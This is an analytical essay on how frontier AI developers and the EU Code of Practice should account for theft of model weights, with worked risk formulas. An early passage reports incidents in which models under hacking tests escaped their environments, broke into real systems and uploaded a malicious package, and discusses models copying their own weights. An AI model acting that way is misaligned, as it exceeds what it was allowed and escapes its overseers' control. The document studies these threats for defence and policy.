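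The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that states have not stolen anything. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A criminal group would probably attract attention by trying to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom, whereas an intelligence service could simply use it. Experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI capabilities.

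A model might also copy its own weights out of its developer's systems. In 2026, several models broke out of the environments where developers were testing their hacking skills. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they were doing. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

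These were break-ins at other organisations, and the companies did not report that any weights had left. In such agents, the model runs on the developer's servers and sends commands to a separate test machine, which carries them out. A model that gets from the test machine onto the internet can therefore act in the outside world while its weights stay on the servers. To copy itself, it would have to break into the systems that hold the weights, move perhaps a terabyte or more of data out without setting off an alarm, and find somewhere to run.

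The incidents do show that models have some of the skills needed for this, and that a single configuration mistake can defeat a test environment even at a company that takes containment seriously. They are weaker evidence about motive, because the models were pursuing their assigned tasks and not trying to escape. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself as a distinct kind of insider. They expect the defences against states to cover much of this threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

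### What tests can prove

A developer that wants credit for its security can offer several kinds of evidence.

An **audit** checks the company's measures against a list. RAND's benchmarks include some established lists, such as a US government standard for protecting sensitive information (at SL3) and the FedRAMP High standards for cloud services (at SL4). An auditor with inside access can settle much of what the December reviews could not, for example by counting the people who can reach the weights. But *AI Security Priorities* lists protocols for auditing AI companies as work still to be done. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and red-teaming to AI developers and would profit if such checks became standard. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

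In a **penetration test**, specialists try to get past particular defences. A **red team** imitates a whole attack and chooses its own route. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. The team should also test what an insider could do. At SL4, RAND says the company should regularly try to steal its own weights, both by hand and with automated tools.

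**Hardware attestation** lets a chip prove what software it is running. The chip signs a statement about its software with a secret key, and an outsider can check the statement without trusting the company's staff. Current chips don't yet provide everything SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on a separate processor, and that commercial designs don't account for an attacker with physical access. These designs also don't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to steal the weights, and attestation can't show whether an employee has been bribed.

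Each method can reveal a weakness, and a red team that reaches the weights proves that theft is possible. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the weights are secure. If ten separate red-team operations with the same chance of success all fail, the result rules out only a chance above about 26% per operation, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take around 300 failures in a row, and no company will commission that many elite attacks.

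Even if a developer knew that a group of a given strength had a 1% chance of stealing the weights, the overall probability of theft would depend on how many groups tried. If 20 such groups tried independently in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%. The developer doesn't know how many groups will try. It may miss some attempts, and it is least likely to detect those by the best attackers.

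Real attackers may also have advantages that a red team lacks. A hired team has weeks or months, whereas an intelligence service has years. The team has to obey the law, so it cannot blackmail an engineer or threaten their family. RAND expects capable states to have methods that security experts don't know about yet, and no tester can try those.

Test results also go out of date. A company may hire new people, add a supplier or open a data centre after a test, and attackers improve too. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If so, a criminal group could soon do what only a state can do now, and a company could lose its SL3 protection without changing anything.

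A security test can show that a particular team, with a given level of access and budget, did not reach the weights in three months. To estimate the chance of theft, for example as 2% this year, an assessor also has to judge who will attack, how often and how well, and much of the relevant information is secret.

### What distillation takes without the weights

A rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

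Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that distillation is otherwise a normal research technique. The agencies objected to its use to extract restricted, proprietary abilities from American models. CyberScoop quotes them describing it as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

Encrypted storage and an isolated network do not prevent distillation, because the rival gets the model's answers as a customer. RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes, and its security levels include a few defences, such as a limit at SL3 on how many requests a user can make with one set of credentials, but a rival can open more accounts. Stricter limits would also affect other paying customers, so a developer cannot block distillation as firmly as it can secure a file.

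Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Those models may still be less capable, particularly on dangerous tasks that the developer's filters block, so better filters also reduce the danger from distillation. Kratsios also warned that distillation can strip away guardrails, but he was referring to those meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which have little to do with weapons.

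## Three ways to count theft in a risk assessment

Once a developer has estimated how much harm a stolen copy of its model could do, and has some idea of how hard the weights are to steal, it has to decide how to combine the two. Under the assume-theft rule, the developer ignores security. Under the expected-risk rule, it multiplies the harm by the chance of theft. Under the proof-of-security rule, it can leave theft out once it has shown that it protects the weights well enough.

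### One formula for the three rules

A simple formula shows how far apart the results can be:

yearly risk = S + p × T

S is the harm people cause in a year using the served model, with its filters, monitoring and bans in place. p is the chance that someone steals the weights that year. T is the harm that follows a theft, including harm in later years, because the thief keeps the copy. S and T count only harm that would not have happened without the model. The formula is a simplification that does not come from any law or company framework, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

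Let S be 1 and T be 100, in any unit of harm. If the chance of theft is 10%, the yearly risk is 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. If better security cuts the chance to 1%, the risk falls to 2. A developer that must assume theft gets 101 in both cases. Under the proof-of-security rule, the result depends on the regulator's standard, which here is a chance of theft of at most 2%.

| Rule | Weak security (p = 10%) | Strong security (p = 1%) |
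|---|---|---|
| Assume-theft | 101 | 101 |
| Expected-risk | 11 | 2 |
| Proof-of-security | 101 | 1 |

If the regulator allows a yearly risk of up to 5, neither developer may release its model under the assume-theft rule, and only the one with strong security may do so under the other two rules. Those two rules can give different results. At a 3% chance of theft, the expected risk is 4, which is within the limit, but the developer fails the 2% standard. If a developer has strong security but a far more dangerous model, with T at 1,000, the expected risk is 11, which is over the limit, but the developer meets the standard and counts a risk of only 1.

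Theft adds more risk than ordinary misuse when p is greater than S/T, which is 1% in the example. If a developer halves S by improving its filters, this threshold falls to 0.5%. Better safeguards on the servers therefore increase the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft.

The two parts of the formula also cover different periods, so an assessment that covers only the period of public service misses part of the risk. Before release, S is close to zero because the public cannot use the model. But *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, points out that models can be stolen before anyone puts them to use. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model could be an especially valuable target if it speeds up AI research, because a country that is behind could use it to catch up. After the developer withdraws a model, S drops to zero again, but the risk of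 theft continues for as long as the company keeps a copy. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is almost 10%.

### How an assessor can estimate S

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for estimating S. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

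They calculate the yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the harm done by a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success: p(t) is the chance for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. (This p is separate from the chance of theft.) S is the value of R with the safeguarded model minus its value with no model at all.

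In this method, safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. If a novice can put Q dangerous requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting around the safeguards. The developer estimates E(r) by paying a red team to try to get around them. The delay makes some novices give up before they have the answers they need, which lowers the average chance of success.

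E(r) is zero for someone who has a stolen copy of the model with its refusals removed. The method can therefore also give a rough estimate of what novices would do if a stolen model became public. The assessor only has to enter the unprotected version of the model, which Clymer and colleagues already do as an intermediate step. The result is a yearly figure for one kind of attacker, so it covers only part of T.

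Clymer and colleagues leave theft out of their calculation, which amounts to setting p to zero in the formula. Their safety case assumes that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. This assumption is reasonable in a worked example about safeguards on a service, but a real developer could hardly make it when, according to Faisal, reviewers place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

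They also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards, in which somebody finds a jailbreak that works on every request. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attempts to cause harm take time. The developer has promised to respond within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. After a theft, novices would still need time to cause harm, but neither response would affect the stolen copy.

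### Different thieves

A single value for T hides large differences between thieves. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that governments with the best hackers would not want terrorists to have a very powerful model. Such a government might use a stolen model itself, try to guard it and perhaps share it with allies. Banerjee adds that publishing the weights would damage its diplomatic relations, because the world would learn who had stolen them.

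Suppose that in a given year there is a 10% chance that a state steals the model and a 1% chance that a criminal group steals it and publishes it at once. The state would do 20 units of harm with the model, and there is a 5% chance that its copy would leak and cause another 400. Theft by the state therefore adds 0.1 × (20 + 0.05 × 400) = 4 to the yearly risk. Publication by the criminals would also cause 400 units of harm, so theft by them adds 0.01 × 400 = 4. The two add the same risk, even though the state is ten times as likely to succeed.

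With S at 1, the total is 9. Security that stops the criminals but not the state would reduce it to 5. This supports another argument in the Apollo member's post, that a developer should reduce the number of groups able to steal its model even if it cannot stop the most capable ones.

The result depends heavily on what the state does with its copy. Banerjee suggests a thief might sell the weights to other countries for $100 million or more, though he doubts they would be worth much. If the state sold the model to three other governments, and each of the four copies had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19%. The state's theft would then add 9.4 instead of 4, not counting any harm the buyers did themselves.

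*Certified Safe* takes nearly the opposite view of states. It argues that the largest risk from frontier AI arises when a foreign state or similarly well-resourced group gets full access to a highly capable model, because having the weights is functionally equivalent to having trained it. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and intensify the race between countries. If the state's own use does harm of 200 instead of 20, its theft adds 22 to the total, and stopping the criminals reduces that total only from 27 to 23.

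Much of this disagreement is about which harms to count. A state that already employs weapons scientists gains little from a model whose main danger is that it helps novices make a known pathogen. The same state might gain a great deal from a model that finds software flaws or speeds up military research. An assessor who counts only terrorism will worry about theft by a state mainly because the weights could leak from there, while one who also counts lost military advantage will consider the theft itself a disaster.

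### When open models catch up

T also shrinks if attackers will soon be able to download an equally capable model. Suppose a stolen copy causes the harm of 100 at a rate of 2 a month for 50 months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after the theft, attackers can use it instead, and the theft accounts for only 12 of the harm. With a 10% chance of theft, theft then adds 1.2 to the yearly risk instead of 10.

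Six months is the lower end of the lag that O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025. In an update that November, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said the lag had shortened, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also describes it as considerably shorter. A short lag may also reduce p, because a model is less worth stealing if a comparable one will soon be free to download. Banerjee gives this as one reason to doubt that stolen weights would fetch a high price.

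There are three reasons not to rely on this too much. First, harm may not be spread evenly over time. If 60 of the 100 comes in the first six months, perhaps because a thief attacks companies before they have fixed their software, T falls only to 60. Second, the open model has to match the stolen one in the dangerous skill itself, and a high score on general tests does not show that it does. Third, S falls too, since an attacker who can use the open model no longer needs to jailbreak the closed one, so theft may still account for much of the remaining harm.

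When an open model catches up, the assessor stops attributing the harm to the theft, but the world is no safer because the same harm may still happen. Every closed developer could use this argument to discount the risk from its own model by pointing to the next open release. A forecast that an open model will catch up within six months is also another guess in the calculation, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to make it optimistic.

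### Assuming the theft has happened

Researchers already use a similar standard for open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of such a model has to analyse the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The assume-theft rule extends this standard to closed models. The rule is practical because a regulator can apply it without knowing anything about the developer's security.

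The main objection to this rule is that it gives developers no credit for security. A company that spent a billion dollars on protecting its weights would get the same result as one that kept them on an office laptop. Developers might still protect their weights for commercial reasons, but the rule would add no incentive.

The rule also treats closed models like open ones, although the UK AI Security Institute points out that developers have many more ways to make a model safer if they keep its weights closed. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on draft American guidance, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advise developers not to publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. If regulators applied the same reasoning to closed models, no company could release a new frontier model. Clymer and colleagues warn more generally that overly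 conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

A defender of the rule can reply that theft is irreversible and that nobody can calculate its likelihood, because no cases have been publicly confirmed.

Some people go further and think that sophisticated state attackers will succeed whatever a company does. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage calls them "security doomers", a term he also applies to people who think that stopping such attackers would slow AI research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their case seriously because attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and some have enormous budgets. The Stuxnet cyberattack, for example, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. If p is close to 100%, the expected-risk rule gives almost the same result as assuming theft.

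Brundage rejects this view for model weights, though he doubts that companies can protect most of their research secrets. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, even among a company's own researchers, and the files are so large that limits on data transfer can help prevent theft. He compares the weights to the secret keys that secure internet traffic, which their holders routinely protect although billions of people depend on them. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for AI companies, because the most important keys can stay locked away and are rarely used, whereas the weights of a popular model have to be in the memory of many chips at once.

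Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, also thought in 2024 that the problem was solvable. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said that companies were not on course to solve it but could do so without new fundamental science. If he and Brundage are right, companies can change the chance of theft, and a rule that fixes it at 100% ignores this.

Because theft is permanent and the developer will have no chance to correct a mistake, T should include all the later harm, and perhaps the limit on the total should be lower. Permanence does not justify fixing p at 100% either. The case for assuming theft is stronger when measuring T. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, sometimes including the weights, so that the estimates are conservative. A regulator could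 require every developer to measure T this way and still let it consider security when deciding whether to release a model.

### Estimating the chance of theft

Under the expected-risk rule, every improvement in security lowers the assessed risk, but the result is only as reliable as the estimate of p. With S at 1 and T at 100, a 0.1% chance of theft gives a risk of 1.1, and a 20% chance gives 21. A developer could defend either estimate of p and has a commercial interest in the lower one.

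Schuett and colleagues consider estimates of this kind too unreliable to be the main basis for deciding whether to release a model. They recommend thresholds based on what a model can do and whether the developer has adequate protections in place. Testers can check capabilities more reliably than anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Schuett and colleagues still regard risk estimates as the more principled measure, and would use them mainly to set the capability thresholds and secondarily to inform the release decision.

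One answer to their objection is to use ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to get them from experts, as the nuclear industry does. In the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for every number in the model, in steps meant to counter overconfidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) feeds such estimates into a network of linked probabilities and draws many samples from it. This gives the assessor a range of possible totals and shows how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty.

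Both works estimate how much AI helps attackers, and neither was designed to predict the theft of weights. Experts would have even less evidence for predicting theft, because there are no confirmed cases to check their answers against. However, the Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to model the risk that remains after safeguards, taking into account the security of the surrounding infrastructure. They can vary each input to see which ones affect the result most.

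A range can be enough for a decision. If the limit is 30, a developer whose chance of theft is anywhere between 0.1% and 20% is below it. If the limit is 5, the developer needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 4%. That may still be hard to establish, since ruling out a chance above 4% per operation would take about 74 failed red-team operations in a row.

Disagreement among experts doesn't justify choosing a low estimate of the chance of theft. If half of them put it at 1% and half at 19%, and the assessor has no reason to prefer either group, the average is 10% and the expected risk is 11. Using only the lower estimate would give an expected risk of 2. RAND's experts disagreed at least this sharply about what it takes to stop a state from stealing weights.

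Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but that a safety case which depends heavily on the details of such a model deserves caution. That caution is essential for theft, because the probability of theft, p, multiplies the largest number in the calculation. Publishing a range for p at least lets outsiders challenge the estimate. If a developer describes the overall risk only as "low", outsiders cannot tell whether the developer assumed a 1% chance of theft or no chance at all.

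### Asking for proof

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a logic close to the proof-of-security rule. It describes two ways to argue that misuse risk is tolerably low. The developer can show that the model is not capable of serious harm, in which case theft hardly matters for that harm. If it is capable, the developer has to rely on safeguards. Many safeguards may fail once an attacker has the weights, so the developer also needs evidence that its security measures would prevent a theft.

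The rule can fail in practice if the standard covers too few kinds of attacker. If it covers only criminals, a developer can pass it and leave theft by states out of the assessment. In the earlier example with two thieves, that developer would report a risk of 1 when the expected risk was 5. Letting the developer check its own security can also weaken the rule, because outsiders then have to take its word for the result.

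Plans for future security are even weaker evidence of security. AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises AI companies' safety plans, said that without more of a plan, one company's promise to protect its weights against states was no better than "trust us". It also expected companies to abandon costly security plans, and said that all of their safety policies explicitly allowed for this. The promised protection may also not be ready when a model becomes dangerous enough to need it. A rule that accepted plans as proof of security would therefore let a developer leave theft out of its risk assessment before it had reduced the risk.

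Requiring the strongest security for every model would answer these doubts, but the Apollo member's post warns that it would greatly slow research, perhaps safety research most of all. Much safety research consists of running experiments on the most capable models. Under strict security, fewer people could run them and they would have to wait for approvals. Some experiments would be impossible because data leaving the network might reveal too much about the weights. Brundage similarly worries that a company that slowed its work by half while its competitors did not would be in an untenable position.

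The best reply is to make the standard depend on what the model can do. Brundage imagines a company giving up convenience for security as its models become more sensitive, with repeated, well-funded penetration tests to check the result. The formula gives a rough guide to how strict the standard should be. A developer that just meets the standard leaves out a risk equal to the highest permitted chance of theft times T. If a regulator is willing to overlook a risk of 0.5, it can allow a chance of theft of up to 5% for a model with T at 10, but only 0.5% for one with T at 100.

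Proof that the weights are secure can also become outdated. Schuett and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models state which conditions would invalidate their safety case. For weight security, these might include a failed penetration test, a large unexplained data transfer, or a new partner that stores the weights in its own data centre. The developer would then have to count theft again until it showed that the problem was solved.

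A regulator could also give a developer separate credit for each kind of attacker it can stop, although none of these authors proposes this. In the example with two thieves, a developer that has proved it can stop criminals would drop their 4 from the total but still have to count the state. If it used the expected risk of a state theft, it would report 1 + 4 = 5. If it had to assume that the state already had the model, it would report 1 + 20 + 0.05 × 400 = 41. For a company at about SL3, the choice between these two figures matters more than any further proof that it can keep criminals out.

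## What the EU Code of Practice asks of the risk assessment

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test each model, including by attacking it, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from its development, release or use. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

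The Act doesn't explain in detail how to carry out such an assessment, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

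Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law, according to a passage quoted by Zacherl (2025), whose unofficial website *Code of Practice* reproduces the text. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a presumption that a developer who complies with the Code also complies with the Act. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only harmonised standards, which are official EU technical standards, create this presumption, and that none exists yet for general-purpose models. The wording of Article 55 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya supports the second view. A developer could therefore follow the Code fully and still have overlooked a risk that the Act required it to assess.

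The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, does not explicitly require developers to assume that a thief has the weights, or explicitly allow them to leave theft out of the risk assessment. A closed developer's obligations depend on several provisions read together.

### Theft as a source of risk

Under the chapter, a developer identifies the systemic risks of its model, writes scenarios for them, tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It may release the model only if they are.

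The Code mentions theft at the risk identification stage, where Appendix 1.3.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. These include "vulnerability to model exfiltration (e.g. model leakage/theft)", vulnerability to "adversarial removal of guardrails", poor infrastructure security, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. A developer that works through this list will consider most of the factors that make a stolen model dangerous. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends the Code's lists of capabilities and other risk factors as close to the state of the art.

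But Measure 2.1 doesn't clearly require developers to use the list of risk sources for the gravest risks. For most risks, a developer identifies candidates, analyses their nature and sources, and then decides which are systemic. Four risks count as systemic for every developer without this analysis: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Read literally, Measure 2.1 doesn't require a developer to assess how theft contributes to the risk of a biological attack. Article 55 of the Act fills this gap by requiring developers to assess systemic risks "including their sources".

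Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk. Its single sentence doesn't mention theft or set a minimum number of scenarios. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which is stricter than the word sounds, so a developer cannot drop a scenario merely because it is inconvenient. The developer can still argue that a theft scenario would add nothing useful, for example because an equally capable model is already free to download.

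Next, under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, the developer models how the harm might occur and estimates its probability and severity. This suits the expected-risk rule much better than the assume-theft rule. But the estimate doesn't have to be a number. The Code gives "moderate" as an example of an adequate result, which a developer can write without disclosing the chance of theft it assumed.

### Testing the model without its safeguards

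In a risk assessment, the glossary's term "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones and counterparts of these with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". A helpful-only version can therefore count as part of the model even if it never leaves the developer's servers. The glossary also defines "use" as use by the developer "or other actors" and doesn't require those actors to have permission, so on the plain wording, a thief who runs a stolen copy is using the model.

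These definitions leave open how much the unprotected version adds to the risk. The glossary qualifies them with the words "as the context requires", and a developer can argue that a helpful-only version on well-guarded servers adds very little. Whether that is true depends on how likely the weights are to be stolen.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires testers to at least match the skills of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The skill they need therefore depends on which scenarios the developer chooses. If the only scenario is a novice typing questions into a chatbot, testers have to match a novice who knows some jailbreaks. If a scenario includes a foreign intelligence service that has the weights, they have to match a team that can retrain the model on specialised data.

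Some requirements apply whichever attacker the developer has in mind. Developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing a model's abilities, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one method. Under Appendix 3.4, testers must have adequate access to the model, including a helpful-only version where appropriate, and enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower the scores. Under the same appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

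A closed developer therefore has to measure dangerous abilities with refusals largely removed, whether or not it assumes that its weights could be stolen. It might skip the heavier retraining that an attacker would need the weights to do. In OpenAI's study, such retraining added little to the biological abilities of gpt-oss, but a developer that leaves it out cannot know whether the same is true of its own model.

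### How robust the safeguards have to be

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough under "adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test them under the same kind of pressure. An attacker can fine-tune a closed model only through the developer's own service or with a copy of the weights, so "fine-tuning attacks" might include attacks that use stolen weights. The phrase would also make sense if it didn't cover theft, since some closed developers offer fine-tuning and the chapter applies to open-weight models too.

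Measure 5.1 also lets developers take into account the model's "release and distribution strategy", which helps those with closed models. A developer can argue that it intends only customers to reach the model, so its safeguards have to withstand customers but not someone who steals the weights. If safeguards had to remain effective after a theft, hardly any closed model with dangerous knowledge in its weights could comply.

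Measure 5.1 lists staged access to the model as one of its safeguards. This can include not offering the weights for public download at first, so keeping the weights closed is itself a safety measure. Appendix 3.3 requires a developer to consider how far its safety measures have been "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" and how likely they are to become less effective. Theft of the weights would end their secrecy and disable most of the other safeguards.

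This is a reasonable argument for counting theft, but Appendix 3.3 is about evaluations of the model, and testers cannot learn from a model's answers whether someone could steal its weights. They would need a security test, which a different part of the Code covers.

### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer defines risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and explains how it uses them. It must then add a safety margin for uncertainty about "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations", which somebody might, for instance, circumvent or deactivate.

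Measure 4.1 is the risk assessment provision that most clearly requires developers to account for theft, because it mentions security as well as safety. If a developer relies on its filters because it believes the weights are secure, it has to allow for the possibility that they are not. Commitment 6, on weight security, also requires the risks from model theft to be acceptable under Commitment 4, which includes Measure 4.1.

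But Measure 4.1 specifies the size of the margin only as "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a developer could include a margin for theft that is too small ever to change a decision. Including a margin is also different from assuming theft. A margin allows for uncertainty about the developer's security, and a developer that had to treat its security as already broken would have no such uncertainty.

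### What the developer has to report

Before release, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. Under Measure 7.3, the report must compare the model's systemic risks when mitigations are in place to its risks when "fully elicited". For a closed model with dangerous abilities, the two estimates could differ greatly.

The estimate for the fully elicited model resembles the harm after a theft, but Measure 7.3 does not specify who is using the model. A developer could assume one novice, a criminal group or everyone with an internet connection, and the estimates would differ widely. If the developer assumes one novice, the AI Office can learn little from the comparison about what would happen if a thief published the weights.

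Measure 7.3 also doesn't require the higher of the two risks to be acceptable. An assume-theft rule would have fit naturally here, since the drafters only needed to require developers to apply their acceptance criteria to the fully elicited model.

Measure 7.2 comes closer to making developers address theft. In the report, the developer has to justify accepting the risks and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. If the justification depends on filters, monitoring and account bans, theft of the weights is an obvious example of such a condition. The developer should therefore have to name theft in the report, even if it leaves theft out of its risk estimate. If a theft happens, Measure 7.6 calls for the developer to update the report within a "reasonable amount of time".

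Outsiders may see much less than the AI Office does. Measure 10.2 only requires developers to publish summaries of their reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

### Two readings of the text

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a provision should have a practical effect), which are general principles of EU law. The same methods produce two plausible readings of the Code on the theft of model weights.

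On the stronger reading, theft could foreseeably lead to harm, so a developer must write a theft scenario and analyse it with the safeguards off. The Code lists theft as a source of risk, which would have little point if developers could ignore it, and it counts versions without mitigations as part of the model. Its recitals also call for "purposive interpretation" focused on systemic risk, and for precaution where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. A complete assessment of theft is not yet possible because there are no publicly confirmed cases.

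There is also good evidence that theft is foreseeable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes closed models as attractive targets for attackers ranging from amateur hackers to states, and cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Developers should come across such findings, because Measure 3.1 requires them to gather relevant outside information, for example through literature reviews. A company that reviewers place at or just below SL3 would find it hard to argue that theft by a state is implausible.

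On the weaker reading, the developer decides which scenarios are "appropriate" and which attackers are "relevant", and may set theft aside if it considers the weights secure enough. The developer can argue that it already deals with theft under the Code's separate security commitment and need not count it again. The recitals also support this reading. Under them, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and where the list of sources is unclear, it should be interpreted in light of both the probability and the severity of harm. If theft is very unlikely, a long analysis of it might be disproportionate.

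The vagueness of the rules also favours the weaker reading. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that compliance still depends partly on developers' own criteria, although the Commission has had enforcement powers since August. Developers also decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. A decision to leave theft out of the scenarios could go unnoticed in the same way.

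The stronger reading is more convincing on whether a developer must consider theft, because a developer cannot sensibly allow for the failure of its security, as Measure 4.1 requires, without considering what would happen if it failed. But the weaker reading is more convincing on how much weight theft must get. The text calls for probabilities, so a developer may give theft a small weight if it can defend the figure. A developer that gives theft no weight because its security is good is in effect applying the proof-of-security rule without a fixed standard of proof.

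### The Code applied to an imagined model

Suppose a signatory wants to release a closed model that would help a novice make a known biological weapon if its refusals were removed. Filters keep customers from getting most of this help. The company's security can stop most criminals but not a determined state.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the developer estimates a 0.1% chance per year that someone uses the public service to carry out a major attack. It estimates the chance would be 5% if the unprotected model were freely available, and it considers anything up to 0.3% acceptable. For simplicity, the example leaves out harm in the years after a theft and has any thief publish the weights at once.

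| Step | Developer that counts theft | Developer that sets theft aside |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (Measure 2.2) | A novice jailbreaks the service; a thief publishes the weights | A novice jailbreaks the service |
| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Helpful-only version with tools, plus retraining on specialised data | Helpful-only version with tools and some fine-tuning |
| Estimated risk (Measure 3.4) | 0.1% plus the chance of theft times 5% | 0.1% |
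| Safety margin (Measure 4.1) | Allows for a mistaken estimate of the chance of theft | Still has to allow for security failing |
| Risk of the fully elicited model (Measure 7.3) | 5% | 5% |

If the chance of theft is 2% a year, the developer that counts theft calculates a total risk of 0.2% and can release the model. If the chance is 10%, the total is 0.6%, twice the limit, and the developer must improve its security or make the model less dangerous before releasing it. The developer that leaves theft out reports 0.1% in both cases and releases the model. Under an assume-theft rule, neither developer could release it, because the risk would be about 5%.

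The AI Office could use the safety margin to challenge the developer that sets theft aside. The gap between the developer's risk estimate and its limit is 0.2 percentage points. If the risk after theft is 5%, that gap is large enough only if the chance of theft is below 4% a year. The developer would therefore have to address the likelihood of theft to defend its margin. However, the Code does not require the AI Office to raise this challenge, which would be harder to make against a developer that reported risk only as "low" or "high".

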